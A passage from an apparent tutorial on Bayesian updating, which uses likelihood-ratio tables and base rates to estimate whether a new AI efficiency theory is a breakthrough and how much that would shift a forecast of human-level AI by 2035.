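| Outsiders can run the method | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| No number predicted in advance | 70% | 90% | 0.78 |
| Savings grow across three model sizes | 60% | 20% | 3 |
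| No rival group uses it yet | 90% | 98% | 0.92 |

The percentages for growing savings are shares of the results with a runnable method. This avoids counting the runnable method twice, because nobody can measure savings from a method that doesn't run. If the other findings are roughly independent, the ratios multiply to about 4.3, which makes the odds 4.3 to 24, or a probability of about 15%.

Two professors have also praised the theory in the newspapers, but both are former colleagues of its inventors and neither has tested the method. The reader gives their praise a ratio of 1, which leaves the estimate at 15%.

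The base rate affects the answer more than any one test does. With the same evidence, a base rate of 1% would give a probability of about 4%, and a base rate of 10% would give about 32%. A reasonable answer is therefore "probably not, but worth watching", with a note of what would change it.

A year later, two competing companies start using the method in their main models. Suppose this happens within a year for 40% of results that lead to a breakthrough and 4% of others, a ratio of 10. Replacing the last row of the table with this finding gives odds of about 47 to 24, or a probability of 66%.

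The effect on a forecast of human-level AI is much smaller. Suppose the reader gives human-level AI a 30% chance by 2035 without this breakthrough and a 50% chance with it. Raising the probability of the breakthrough from 4% to 15% moves the overall chance only from about 31% to 33%. Now suppose AI systems unexpectedly begin to complete month-long projects on their own, and this is twice as likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. That would raise the reader's 31% to about 47%. The theoretical result moves the forecast less because it matters only if it leads to a breakthrough, and then only as much as the breakthrough raises the chance of human-level AI by 2035.
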